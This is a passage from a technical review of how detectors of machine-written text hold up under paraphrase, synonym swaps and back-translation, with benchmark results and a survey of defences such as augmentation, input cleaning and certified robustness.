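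Newer detectors use the same probabilities in more elaborate ways. DetectGPT changes a few words and checks how far the text's probability drops, since the drop is usually larger for machine-written text. Fast-DetectGPT estimates this drop with much less computation. Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models, which helps when a text is hard to predict only because its subject is unusual. Lastde treats the probabilities as a time series and looks for patterns in how they rise and fall. None of these detectors needs labeled training texts, though someone still has to set the threshold for classifying a text as machine-written.

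Other detectors are trained encoders, usually RoBERTa models fine-tuned on human-written and machine-written texts. RADAR's developers also trained a paraphraser to fool the encoder.

A third approach counts n-grams of words, characters or parts of speech. Part-of-speech n-grams record only grammar, so "the old bank" becomes "article, adjective, noun". Replacing "old" with "ancient" changes the word n-grams but not this sequence.

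### DIPPER and the first tests

Much of the alarm about paraphrase goes back to a 2023 paper by Krishna, Song and colleagues, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters that rewrites whole paragraphs and can reorder their content. They trained it on passages from foreign novels with more than one English translation, because two translations of a paragraph are paraphrases of each other.

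They had GPT-2 continue passages from Wikipedia, paraphrased each continuation once, and measured how much of it the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate. These are the results for DIPPER's strongest setting:

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 28.5% |

The study became well known for DetectGPT's collapse under paraphrase, but even before paraphrase DetectGPT worked well only on text from the oldest of the three language models tested. It detected 14% of the unaltered text from OPT, a later open model, and none from GPT-3.5. RankGen, a model for judging how well a passage continues a prompt, detected twice as much text from each of the three models after paraphrase as before. This was an early sign that paraphrase can make text easier to detect.

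### Two benchmarks

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, tested this on a much larger scale. Their benchmark contains over 6 million texts from 11 language models in eight domains, such as news, recipes and poetry. They altered the texts in 11 ways without consulting any detector. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that six of their 12 detectors caught at a 5% false positive rate:

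| Detector | Original | DIPPER | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |
| Originality (commercial) | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| GLTR (token ranks) | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% |

The RoBERTa detector improved under both attacks. Dugan and colleagues suggest this is because DIPPER is a version of Google's T5 model and the synonyms came from BERT. T5 and BERT date from about the same time as GPT-2 and RoBERTa and had similar training data, so the attacks may have made the texts more like those the detector was trained on.

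*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on text from four domains and four language models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. The paraphrases came from DIPPER, back-translation with Google Translate, and polishing by a language model. Paraphrasing reduced the average AUROC of 11 training-free detectors from 0.78 to 0.62, while four trained encoders stayed at about 0.99.

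Training on paraphrases doesn't fully explain the encoders' advantage. A RoBERTa detector trained only on unaltered machine-written text still had an F1 of 0.95 on paraphrased text, compared with 0.98 when it was trained on paraphrases. Its F1 was only 0.64 on text with typing errors and word swaps.

The trained encoders' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when only the benchmark's human texts were paraphrased. The drop suggests that they often mistook paraphrased human writing for machine writing, but mislabeled test data may be a simpler explanation. Shill and Nandi found that in one of DetectRL's prepared test sets, a third of the texts labeled human were machine-written. If this was the set with the paraphrased human texts, even a perfect detector would have had an AUROC of only 0.83 (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5).

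### Nine detectors on the same texts

In October 2026, Shill and Nandi published a test of nine detectors on texts from both benchmarks. They took the DetectRL texts from the source files to avoid the mislabeled set. From each benchmark they used 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents, and altered both classes in the same way. In the RAID results below, Fast-DetectGPT appears three times because it ran on three different language models. The detection rates use a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts:

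| Detector | AUROC, original → DIPPER | Caught, original | Caught, DIPPER | Caught, synonyms | Human texts flagged, DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 → 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 30% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 → 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 22% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 → 0.907 | 58% | 53% | 23% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 → 0.849 | 38% | 26% | 11% | 7% |
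| Lastde | 0.840 → 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Average log probability | 0.752 → 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| Average log rank | 0.771 → 0.708 | 23% | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 → 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 16% | 3% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 0.724 → 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 17% | 7% |

DIPPER raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors but lowered the detection rate for all of them. Shill and Nandi explain that paraphrasing made the scores of the machine-written texts more uniform. Presumably fewer of these texts scored like human writing, but fewer also scored high enough to cross the strict detection threshold.

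Paraphrase weakened Binoculars much less than it had weakened DetectGPT in 2023. Detection by Binoculars fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 13), but detection by average log probability still fell by about 70%.

The last column shows that DIPPER's paraphrasing itself leaves traces that Binoculars detects. Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, compared with 1% of the originals, although the paraphrases contained no wording from the language models in the benchmark. When DIPPER had paraphrased both the human and the machine texts, the AUROC of Binoculars was 0.81, lower than on unaltered text. The gain to 0.935 therefore came from comparing paraphrased machine text with unparaphrased human text.

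On DetectRL, by contrast, DIPPER raised the detection rate for five detectors, including Binoculars (from 73% to 78%) and RADAR (from 41% to 55%). It lowered the rate slightly for three and left one unchanged. The benchmarks differ in domains and language models, and the results don't show which difference matters. Claims about how paraphrase affects detection should therefore specify the texts tested.

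### Why synonyms do more damage

The synonym attack on RAID replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical text. It kept the meaning better than DIPPER did, with an average sentence similarity of 0.92 compared with 0.87, but still reduced the detection rate of Binoculars from 74% to 30%.

A calculation shows why a few unusual words matter so much to detectors of this kind. Suppose a swap replaces a word with a probability of 0.2 by one with a probability of 0.002. The logarithm falls by log 100, or 4.6, which lowers the average over a 200-token text by 0.023. The difference between perplexities of 30 and 40 is log (40/30), or 0.29, so 13 such swaps would make a typical machine-written text as unpredictable as a typical human one. (An unexpected word can also make the words after it harder to predict, which this calculation ignores.)

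A paraphraser like DIPPER changes the average token probability much less than synonym replacement with BERT does, because it is a language model and mostly chooses words that fit the new sentence. BERT selects synonyms one at a time, and they fit less well. These synonyms made human texts less predictable too, but by Shill and Nandi's measure, the Binoculars scores of machine-written texts fell more than twice as far as those of human texts.

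The trained detectors lost little AUROC, 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for RoBERTa, but their detection rates at the strict threshold fell by about a third for RADAR and a quarter for RoBERTa. Binoculars still caught more of the altered texts than either of them, so a user who can tolerate very few false alarms might prefer it even though it is less robust.

### Back-translation

DetectRL's back-translations affected the detectors much more than DIPPER did. For each detector, the table compares back-translated machine text with unaltered human text (one-sided) and with back-translated human text (two-sided):

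| Detector | AUROC, original | One-sided | Two-sided | Machine texts caught, before → after | Human texts flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 73% → 9% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 65% → 7% | 0% |
| Lastde | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 56% → 4% | 0% |
| Average log probability | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 42% → 1% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 41% → 43% | 37% |
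| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 17% → 7% | 0% |

Back-translation made the detectors based on token probabilities almost useless at their original thresholds. The one-sided AUROC of 0.25 for average log probability means that a back-translated machine text usually scored as less machine-like than an ordinary human text. The translation system presumably introduced words to which the scoring model assigned low probability.

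The AUROC rose back to 0.85 once the human texts had also been through Google Translate. Back-translation had made both classes less predictable, so most machine-written texts still scored above most human ones. A detector could use this difference if its threshold were set on back-translated human texts, but its operator would have to know which texts had been back-translated.

Back-translation instead raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956 in the one-sided test, but RADAR was mostly detecting the translation. In the two-sided test, its AUROC was 0.554, little better than guessing. At the strict threshold, it flagged 43% of the back-translated machine texts and 37% of the back-translated human texts. Its training against a paraphraser may have taught it to treat signs of rewriting as evidence of a machine.

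In the study, altering only the machine-written texts significantly raised AUROC for 31 of 162 combinations of detector and attack, while altering both the machine-written and human-written texts significantly raised it for none.

Polishing may be the rewrite most relevant to false accusations, since many people ask a language model to improve their own drafts. In DetectRL, Binoculars flagged 14% of polished human texts as machine-written, and RADAR flagged 9%. These flags count as errors only if polished human texts are labelled as human-written.

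### The model that wrote the text

A detector's performance depends heavily on which language model wrote the text. Shill and Nandi scored unaltered RAID texts separately for 11 models and two decoding methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's texts but 0.430 on sampled text from MPT, an open model. This 0.570 gap is about three times the loss from its worst attack, synonym substitution. For eight of the nine detectors, the gap between the best and worst model was larger than the loss from any attack. The exception was RoBERTa, which lost more when the attack inserted invisible characters.

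The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it uses the two extremes of 22 groups with only about 33 texts each, while the attack losses are averages over all models. Still, the same pattern appears in the much larger samples of the full RAID data, where Binoculars detected 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 45.2% of those from MPT's base version at a 5% false positive rate.

In RAID, base models, which are not trained for conversation, are harder to detect than chat models. Few people write essays with base models, so this gap overstates the problem for everyday use. But detectability can also vary widely among chat models. In a mix of altered and unaltered DetectRL texts, Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.97 for Binoculars on Llama 2 and 0.55 on Claude Instant. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and detection rates may be quite different for current ones.

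Text length also affects detection. When Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rate rose from 24% to 74%, but the detector also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

### Few misses, many false alarms

A RoBERTa detector tested by Creanga and Dinu withstood back-translation far better than the probability-based detectors had. They translated machine-written texts from English into French, then German, then back into English, and 2% evaded the detector. When Mistral-7B, a small open language model, reworded texts three times to make them sound more human, 5% evaded it.

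But the same detector flagged 76.3% of the human-written scientific abstracts at its default threshold. Low evasion means little with so many false alarms, because a detector that flagged every text would never miss a machine-written one. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9999 removed the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of the machine-written texts.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's AUROC of 1.000 on scientific abstracts. With a perfect ranking, some threshold should separate the two classes. The results may come from different samples, or each domain may need its own threshold, as Creanga and Dinu recommend.

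They attribute the detector's robustness to varied vocabulary. The share of distinct verbs among all verbs was 0.57 in the human texts, 0.76 in the machine-written ones and 0.92 in Mistral's rewrites. They conclude that trying to make a text sound human made it easier to detect, but the detector's average score fell slightly, from 0.9999 to 0.9491. The rewrites also averaged only 18 verbs, down from 50, and a shorter text has fewer chances to repeat a verb. The rise in variety may therefore reflect length more than style.

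Most of the machine-written texts came from a single older model, Bloomz, so it is also unclear what the detector had learned. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found that in 1,882 Russian documents the name of the source alone separated human from machine-written text almost perfectly, because the two classes came from different places. A detector trained on such data can score well by recognizing the sources. It may also withstand paraphrase if the rewrite keeps the source's typical subjects or format.

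Kirichenko also compared texts that the same models wrote for the same tasks under different instructions. Changing the instructions lowered the scores from three detection methods and raised the score from the fourth. The methods evidently measure different things, although all four are meant to measure how machine-like a text is.

### Events instead of words

In theory, a detector could withstand paraphrase by relying on the events in a text instead of its wording, since a paraphrase should leave the events and their order unchanged. Event-based detectors compare the order of events in human and machine-written texts, on the assumption that a language model is worse at imitating how a human story unfolds than at imitating its vocabulary.

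Creanga and Dinu tested a simple version that used verbs to represent events. Mistral's rewrites changed about 87% of the verb sequence. In one text, "analyze" and "discover" became "examine" and "reveal". The events were the same, but the detector could not match them because it compared the words.

The detector had hardly worked on the unaltered texts either. Its best AUROC was 0.577, on how-to articles, and in the other four domains it scored below 0.5. The experiment shows that paraphrase changes verbs, but not how much useful evidence a working event-based detector would lose. A program that recognized "analyze" and "examine" as the same kind of event might withstand paraphrase much better. Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that a full event extractor could behave differently, so their conclusion that more abstract features don't improve robustness applies only to the version they tested.

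### Fingerprints in n-grams

Simple counts can detect machine-written text surprisingly well. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on n-grams of words, characters and parts of speech. On four public datasets, its F1 was between 0.95 and 0.99, close to the best published results from neural networks. They also replaced the n-grams with BERT embeddings and tested both versions on text paraphrased by DIPPER:

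| Features | Classifier | F1, original | F1, DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | Decision trees | 0.992 | 0.761 |
| BERT embeddings | Decision trees | 0.992 | 0.848 |
| BERT embeddings | Logistic regression | 0.998 | 0.811 |

With the same decision rule, the n-gram features lost more performance than the embeddings. The decision rule also mattered, as the difference between the two embedding classifiers shows. Two existing detectors that had done badly on the original texts did better on texts paraphrased with DIPPER; one of them, GPTZero, rose from 0.41 to 0.64.

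McGovern and colleagues treat each language model as an author with its own style, which may explain the losses. Their classifier did about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but it missed many more texts from language models that were not in its training data. DIPPER was presumably missing from the detectors' training data too. Its paraphrases would then replace the ChatGPT patterns a detector had learned with patterns it had not.

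Paraphrase doesn't remove a model's habits completely, though. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tried to identify which of eight language models had written a response, before and after another language model paraphrased it in full. They used logistic regression for every kind of feature, so the comparison is unusually fair. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time:

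| Features | Original | Paraphrased | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and character n-grams | 80.1% | 68.2% | 18% |
| Sentence embeddings | 66.0% | 57.8% | 15% |
| Vocabulary statistics and parts of speech | 60.7% | 53.3% | 15% |
| Length, layout and punctuation | 52.4% | 48.1% | 11% |

N-grams lost the most accuracy but still identified the source better than any other single kind of feature. The features differed much less in how much accuracy they lost than in how accurate they were at the start. If the classifiers were also trained on paraphrases, the figures measure how much identifying information survives in the text, and a classifier trained without paraphrases could do worse. The task was also easier than ordinary detection in one respect, because the true source was always one of the eight candidates.

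### Learned style

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested style embeddings of the kind used to recognize human authors. Their detector, StyleDetect, has 100 sample texts from the language model it is looking for and checks how close a new text is to them in style. Detectors based on token probabilities have no such samples. To allow for this advantage, Rivera Soto and colleagues also built SemDetect, which compares the text with the same 100 samples by meaning instead of style. They tested the detectors on Reddit comments from three language models and measured AUROC:

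| Rewrite | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Style transfer (TinyStyler) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Averaged over all the attacks in the study, StyleDetect had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for SemDetect, 0.70 for Binoculars and 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT. The samples alone don't explain StyleDetect's advantage, because SemDetect scored much lower.

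TinyStyler rewrites a text to resemble samples of a particular person's writing. It lowered StyleDetect's performance the most but raised Binoculars' from 0.79 to 0.92, because the rewriting model changed the style and added its own statistical traces. DIPPER had a similar but weaker effect.

Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that the original model's style survives these attacks, but their results also allow another explanation. AUROC compares the rewritten texts with human texts, so a high value shows only that the rewritten texts resemble the 100 samples more than human texts do. If language models share a general style, a paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini would stay close to the samples even if it had lost every stylistic feature specific to the original model. Which explanation is correct matters for identifying the model, but not for deciding whether a machine wrote the text.

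Modarres and colleagues' results support the idea that some specific habits survive, because their classifiers had to tell language models apart. So both explanations may be partly true.

StyleDetect's results look surprisingly good next to the earlier stylometry experiments, in which back-translation removed about half of human authors' detectable style. An authorship classifier has to identify one author among many candidates, while StyleDetect only has to distinguish machine-written text from human-written text, and text paraphrased by a machine still belongs to the machine-written class.

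Detectors that use token probabilities can do much worse when the text imitates a particular author. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, trained language models further on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had them continue passages from the books. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text but fell to 0.09 on one model's imitations, which means it usually rated the imitations as more likely to be human than the human-written text.

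Gao and colleagues argue that some features that usually mark text as machine-written instead mark it as human when a model imitates a strong personal style. The choice of authors may also have contributed, because language models have probably seen these famous books in training, which would make the human passages unusually predictable. On personal blogs, which models are less likely to have seen, the results were less extreme, with Fast-DetectGPT scoring between 0.58 and 0.99 depending on the model.

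Systems built to rewrite text so that it evades detectors still succeed, including against StyleDetect when it has only one document to classify. With several documents from the same source, the difference between human and machine writing becomes detectable again.

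## Defences and which features they help

A developer can make a classifier harder to evade by changing its training texts, combining several kinds of features, or processing each text before classifying it. Most published defences for neural networks work through training, according to Goyal and colleagues. Each approach helps some features more than others, and some approaches lower accuracy on unaltered texts.

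### Training on rewritten copies

Data augmentation adds rewritten copies of the training texts, with the same labels. In a word n-gram model, the copies can add weight to synonyms that were rare in the original texts. They can also add weight to phrasing typical of the paraphraser, depending on which classes the developer augments.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. "Verify" occurs in 20% of the phishing and 2% of the legitimate emails, "confirm" in 2% of each, and "additionally" in 1% of each. No email contains both "verify" and "confirm". A paraphraser then makes one copy of each email, replaces "verify" with "confirm" in half the copies that contain it, and adds "additionally" to another 10% of all copies. The naive Bayes weights come out as follows:

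| Word | No copies | Copies of phishing only | Copies of both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| confirm | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| additionally | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

"Confirm" becomes evidence of phishing whether the developer adds paraphrased copies of both classes or only of the phishing emails. But if only the phishing emails are copied, "additionally" gets an even higher weight, and the filter will treat customers who use the same paraphraser as suspicious. Copying both classes avoids this. The fake-news detector that rejected real news paraphrased by ChatGPT had learned a similar shortcut.

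For an encoder, the paraphrased copies surround each original with more points that have the same label, and training moves the decision boundary away from them. This widens each label's region mainly in the directions that the paraphraser moves texts, so a different kind of rewrite may still cross the boundary.

Results on unfamiliar rewrites are mixed. SheepDog withstood rewrites from a different language model than the one that wrote its training copies, though both sets of rewrites targeted similar styles. Training BERT on back-translated copies helped much less. RADAR, which was trained with a paraphraser, withstood synonym swaps fairly well, but not back-translation. Kirichenko cites a 2024 stress test that covered editing, paraphrase, changed prompts and text written jointly by people and models. Detection quality fell by 35%, and no system withstood all four.

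Some training methods don't need rewritten copies. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors of machine-written text together with a small second network. The second network classifies several texts from the same class joined into one, which is easier than classifying a single text because longer texts contain more evidence. The detector's outputs control how much of each text reaches the second network, so training the second network also corrects the detector.

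On unaltered paragraphs, this raised RADAR's average detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 72.4% to 74.3% on DetectRL and from 69.5% to 74.8% on student essays. The results for individual language models had margins of error of several points, so the smaller gain, on DetectRL, may be due to chance. The improved detectors also did better on back-translated and polished texts, although they generally caught fewer of these than of unaltered texts. Since developers discard the second network after training, the method doesn't slow the detector down.

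### Combining features

Combining two kinds of features can help only if they fail on different texts. TF-IDF and DistilBERT shared most of their errors on the altered phishing emails, so combining them could have helped only a little.

Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers*, combined two sets of features that failed differently. The first was ten statistics, including two readability scores, measures of how word frequencies are distributed, and counts of idioms and clichés. The second was a RoBERTa embedding of 1,024 numbers. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on the statistics alone, the embedding alone, and both together, using human web text and text from a small version of GPT-2.

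They then attacked 200 texts with TextFooler and with DeepWordBug, which introduces small spelling errors. The attacks could change texts of either class, and they had access to the classifier's confidence:

| Features | Accuracy, original | After TextFooler | After DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 70.5% | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa embedding | 78.0% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Both | 81.0% | 58.5% | 74.5% |

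Joining the features slightly improved accuracy on the original texts. Under TextFooler, the combined classifier was far more robust than the embedding alone, but no more accurate than the statistics alone. The embedding helped only against DeepWordBug, where the combination scored 6.5 points higher than the statistics alone.

The statistics probably held up because a single word swap hardly changes a readability score, which depends on sentence length and the number of long words. A paraphrase that splits every long sentence in two would change the score a good deal. The experiment covered only word and character edits, so it doesn't show that these statistics would protect a detector against paraphrase. The result is also about old language models. On unaltered text from GPT-3, the combined classifier was right only 60% of the time.

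A change in a fragile feature can still reverse a classifier's decision when a stable feature is unaffected. Suppose a classifier flags texts that score above zero, and one text gets 2 points from an embedding and 1 from style statistics. If an attack lowers only the embedding's contribution, to −0.5, the total is 0.5 and the classifier still flags the text. If the attack lowers it to −1.5, the total is −0.5 and the classifier doesn't flag the text.

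Combining separate detectors with a simple rule also means trading missed detections against false alarms. After back-translation, Binoculars missed most machine-written texts, while RADAR caught more of them but also flagged over a third of the human-written ones. Flagging a text when either detector does would keep all of RADAR's false alarms. Flagging it only when both do would catch no more machine-written texts than Binoculars catches alone.

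### Cleaning the input

A defender can reverse some attacks exactly. Shill and Nandi wrote a cleaning program that deletes invisible characters, collapses extra spaces, and uses a list of 47 pairs to turn look-alike characters back into ordinary letters. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters. For the detector that uses average log probability, cleaning cut the false alarm rate on these texts from 98% to the intended 1%.

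The program restored none of the texts with swapped synonyms. A synonym is an ordinary English word, so it doesn't stand out as a Cyrillic letter inside an English word does, and nothing in the text shows which word it replaced.

Overly broad cleaning can also increase false alarms on unaltered human writing. The short list removed 62% of the substituted characters and caused no additional false alarms. A much longer official list of look-alike characters removed 98%, but it raised false alarms for four of the nine detectors.

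### Translating the input

Round-trip translation can undo some of the word swaps that cleaning can't. A word-swapping attack often ends with an unusual synonym that pushes the text just over the decision boundary. The translation system may replace that synonym with a more common word, which moves the text back across the boundary.

Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, tested back-translation as a defence on film reviews that six attacks had altered until BERT misjudged their sentiment. They translated each review into Spanish, German and French, and back again from each language. For over 66% of the reviews, at least one of the three translations restored BERT's correct answer.

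A defender who uses only one language would do less well. About half of the reviews altered by TextFooler still fooled BERT after translation through any single language, even though TextFooler's changes were the easiest to undo among the six attacks. A defender who uses three languages has to decide what to do when the classifier's answers differ between translations. Requiring at least two translations to produce the correct answer stops fewer attacks.

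The 66% figure also leaves out ordinary reviews, some of which BERT may misclassify after translation. For sentiment, this loss of accuracy is probably small, since back-translation hardly affected accuracy in the 17-language experiment described earlier.

Translating every input could harm detectors of machine-written text far more than it helps them. In the previous section's two-sided tests, which put both classes through the translator, Binoculars lost much of its accuracy and RADAR did little better than guessing. An authorship classifier would have a similar problem, since back-translation removes some of the style it needs. Translation is better suited to classifiers that label content, because most of the evidence they use survives it.

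Attackers can also prepare for this defense. Bhandari and Chen changed three of the attacks so that the search accepted only texts that still fooled BERT after translation through chosen languages. The new versions succeeded on 60% to 75% as many reviews as the originals. After translation through a language the search had not used, 67% to 74% of the new TextFooler examples still fooled BERT, compared with about 51% of ordinary TextFooler examples.

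The stricter search changed more words. For TextFooler on Yelp reviews, the share of words changed rose from 41% to 56%. Bhandari and Chen found little change in automatic similarity scores overall, but after so many replacements people would need to check whether the reviews keep their original meaning.

### Paraphrasing or shortening the input

A defender could instead paraphrase every text before classifying it, hoping to remove an attacker's odd wording. Shill and Nandi tested a defence built on DIPPER and found that it failed. It failed because DIPPER leaves its own traces in every text it rewrites, including texts written by people.

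One defence is to delete parts of a text, which avoids adding new traces. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) had detectors score short passages, remove a limited number that looked clearly human, and then score the rest. They reasoned that even a fully machine-written text contains common phrases that any person might use, and that these dilute the evidence of machine authorship.

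On unaltered essays, this method raised a RoBERTa detector's average detection rate from 54.6% to 60.4% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Deleting passages at random lowered the rate to 50.8%, so the choice of passages mattered. RADAR improved by 2.3 points on the essays but did not improve on Reuters news. The method also made the RoBERTa detector more robust to DIPPER, polishing and back-translation. It can double the running time because the detector processes each text twice.

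### Trying to recover the original wording

Paraphrase inversion trains a language model to reconstruct a person's original text from a machine paraphrase of it. Shill and Nandi cite a 2025 study in which this raised the AUROC of detection by 22%, and note that their own test with DIPPER had the opposite outcome. This may be because DIPPER produces another paraphrase, while an inversion model tries to undo the paraphrasing.

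Inversion can't recover all of the original wording, because many originals could have led to the same paraphrase. If a paraphraser changes "but" to "however", it's impossible to tell from the paraphrase alone whether the original had "but", "yet" or "still".

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, used the same task to train a style representation called LUSR. During training, a language model receives a paraphrase and two encodings of the original text, one of its meaning and one of its style, and has to reconstruct the original. The meaning encoder stays fixed, so the style encoder can reduce the reconstruction error only by recording what the paraphrase and the meaning encoder leave out, such as punctuation and sentence structure. The training doesn't require knowing who wrote each text.

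Detection scores here are the area under the curve at false positive rates of up to 1%, apparently scaled so that 50 means guessing. With five samples from the language model in question, LUSR scored 96, against 89 for the best version of the author-recognition model LUAR and 62 for ordinary sentence embeddings. With one sample, LUSR scored 69, the same as Binoculars, which uses no samples.

The scores fell when DIPPER paraphrased some test texts, even on a mild setting that doesn't reorder the content. When the detector also had samples of DIPPER's paraphrases, LUSR's score stayed above 90 even if most test texts were paraphrases. LUSR had learned style from paraphrases by another model, Mistral-7B, so some of its robustness carried over to DIPPER, but the best results required knowing in advance which paraphraser would be used.

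A second detector based on LUSR needed no samples at test time. On unaltered texts from language models missing from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary trained classifier. On unfamiliar subjects and genres, the classifier did better, with 0.95 compared with 0.91 for LUSR. The style encoder was trained only on English Reddit posts, so it may do worse on legal or medical writing.

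A company that runs a language model can detect paraphrased outputs without relying on style by storing everything the model writes and searching for a stored text with nearly the same content. Kirichenko cites a 2023 result in which a search through 15 million stored texts found 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. This method works only for the company's own model and requires keeping users' texts.

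### Recognizing rewritten text

Another approach is to detect the rewriting itself. Early research concentrated on plagiarism, because students could use "word spinners", programs that replace words with synonyms, to defeat software that looks for matching passages. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021), several classifiers reached F1 scores above 99% on text from one such tool, SpinBot. They did worse on text from another, SpinnerChief, which they had not been trained on. SpinnerChief's output was easier to recognize when it had more words replaced.

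Language models paraphrase more naturally, so later studies tested detectors on their output. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Language Models Good Plagiarists?*, published the first large collection of documents paraphrased by BERT and similar models. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022) added paraphrases by GPT-3. The ranges below cover research papers, student theses and Wikipedia articles. The figures are F1 scores, except for those of human readers, which are accuracies:

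| Detector | SpinnerChief | BERT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 79–85% | 63–69% | 51–56% |
| Word vectors, naive Bayes | 58–67% | 60–63% | 51–53% |
| BERT | 57–65% | 75–83% | 51–53% |
| Longformer | 67–78% | 65–70% | 51–55% |
| GPT-3 | 80–83% | 81–87% | 64–67% |

People and the smaller models scored close to chance, about 50%, at recognizing GPT-3's paraphrases. GPT-3 did best on them but still missed many. BERT was much better at recognizing paraphrases by BERT than those by SpinnerChief, which again suggests that detectors learn patterns specific to particular tools. These results are old, and neither the paraphrasers nor the detectors represent current systems.

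Even a detector that reliably identified rewriting would be poor at identifying cheating. Suppose 500 of 10,000 essays are plagiarized and reworded by software, while 30% of the 9,500 honest students have used a translator or paraphraser on their own drafts. If the detector flags 90% of reworded essays and 1% of the others, it flags 450 plagiarized essays and about 2,632 honest ones, so only 15% of the flagged essays are plagiarized. A teacher still has to find the source to show plagiarism. Similarly, a legitimate email is still legitimate after its sender runs it through a translator.

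Recognizing a rewrite could still help a classifier choose the right threshold. As the previous section explained, average log probability can separate back-translated machine texts from back-translated human ones, but only with a threshold suited to translated writing. A program that recognized translated texts could send them to a copy of the detector with that threshold. Its mistakes would put texts under the wrong threshold, so developers would have to test the program and the detectors together.

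### Guarantees for listed word swaps

A certified defence proves that no permitted change can alter a classifier's answer. For text, the developer usually lists the permitted replacements for each word, and the guarantee covers every combination of them.

With a linear word-count classifier, the proof is simple arithmetic. The phishing filter from the section on word n-grams gave an email a score of 2.9 when it contained "verify", "suspended", "immediately" and "password". If each of the first three words has one permitted synonym, there are eight versions of the email. Making all three swaps gives the lowest score, 0.1, which is still above the threshold of zero, so the filter's classification of this email is certified against those swaps. But if the attacker uses "validate", which isn't on the list and has a weight of 0.1, the score drops to −0.1 and the email passes.

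The calculation is harder for neural networks because the effects of the swaps don't add up, and even a short sentence can have over a million versions. Instead of checking each version, a program can calculate limits on each layer's output that hold for all of them. These limits are often too loose to prove anything unless the developer trains the network to keep them tight, which typically reduces its accuracy on unaltered text.

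Such a guarantee doesn't cover free paraphrase, because nobody can list every way of rewording a passage. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, so a filter that labels every email as phishing would pass any certification test. And if the list wrongly includes a word with a different meaning, the classifier has to keep its answer even when the correct label has changed.
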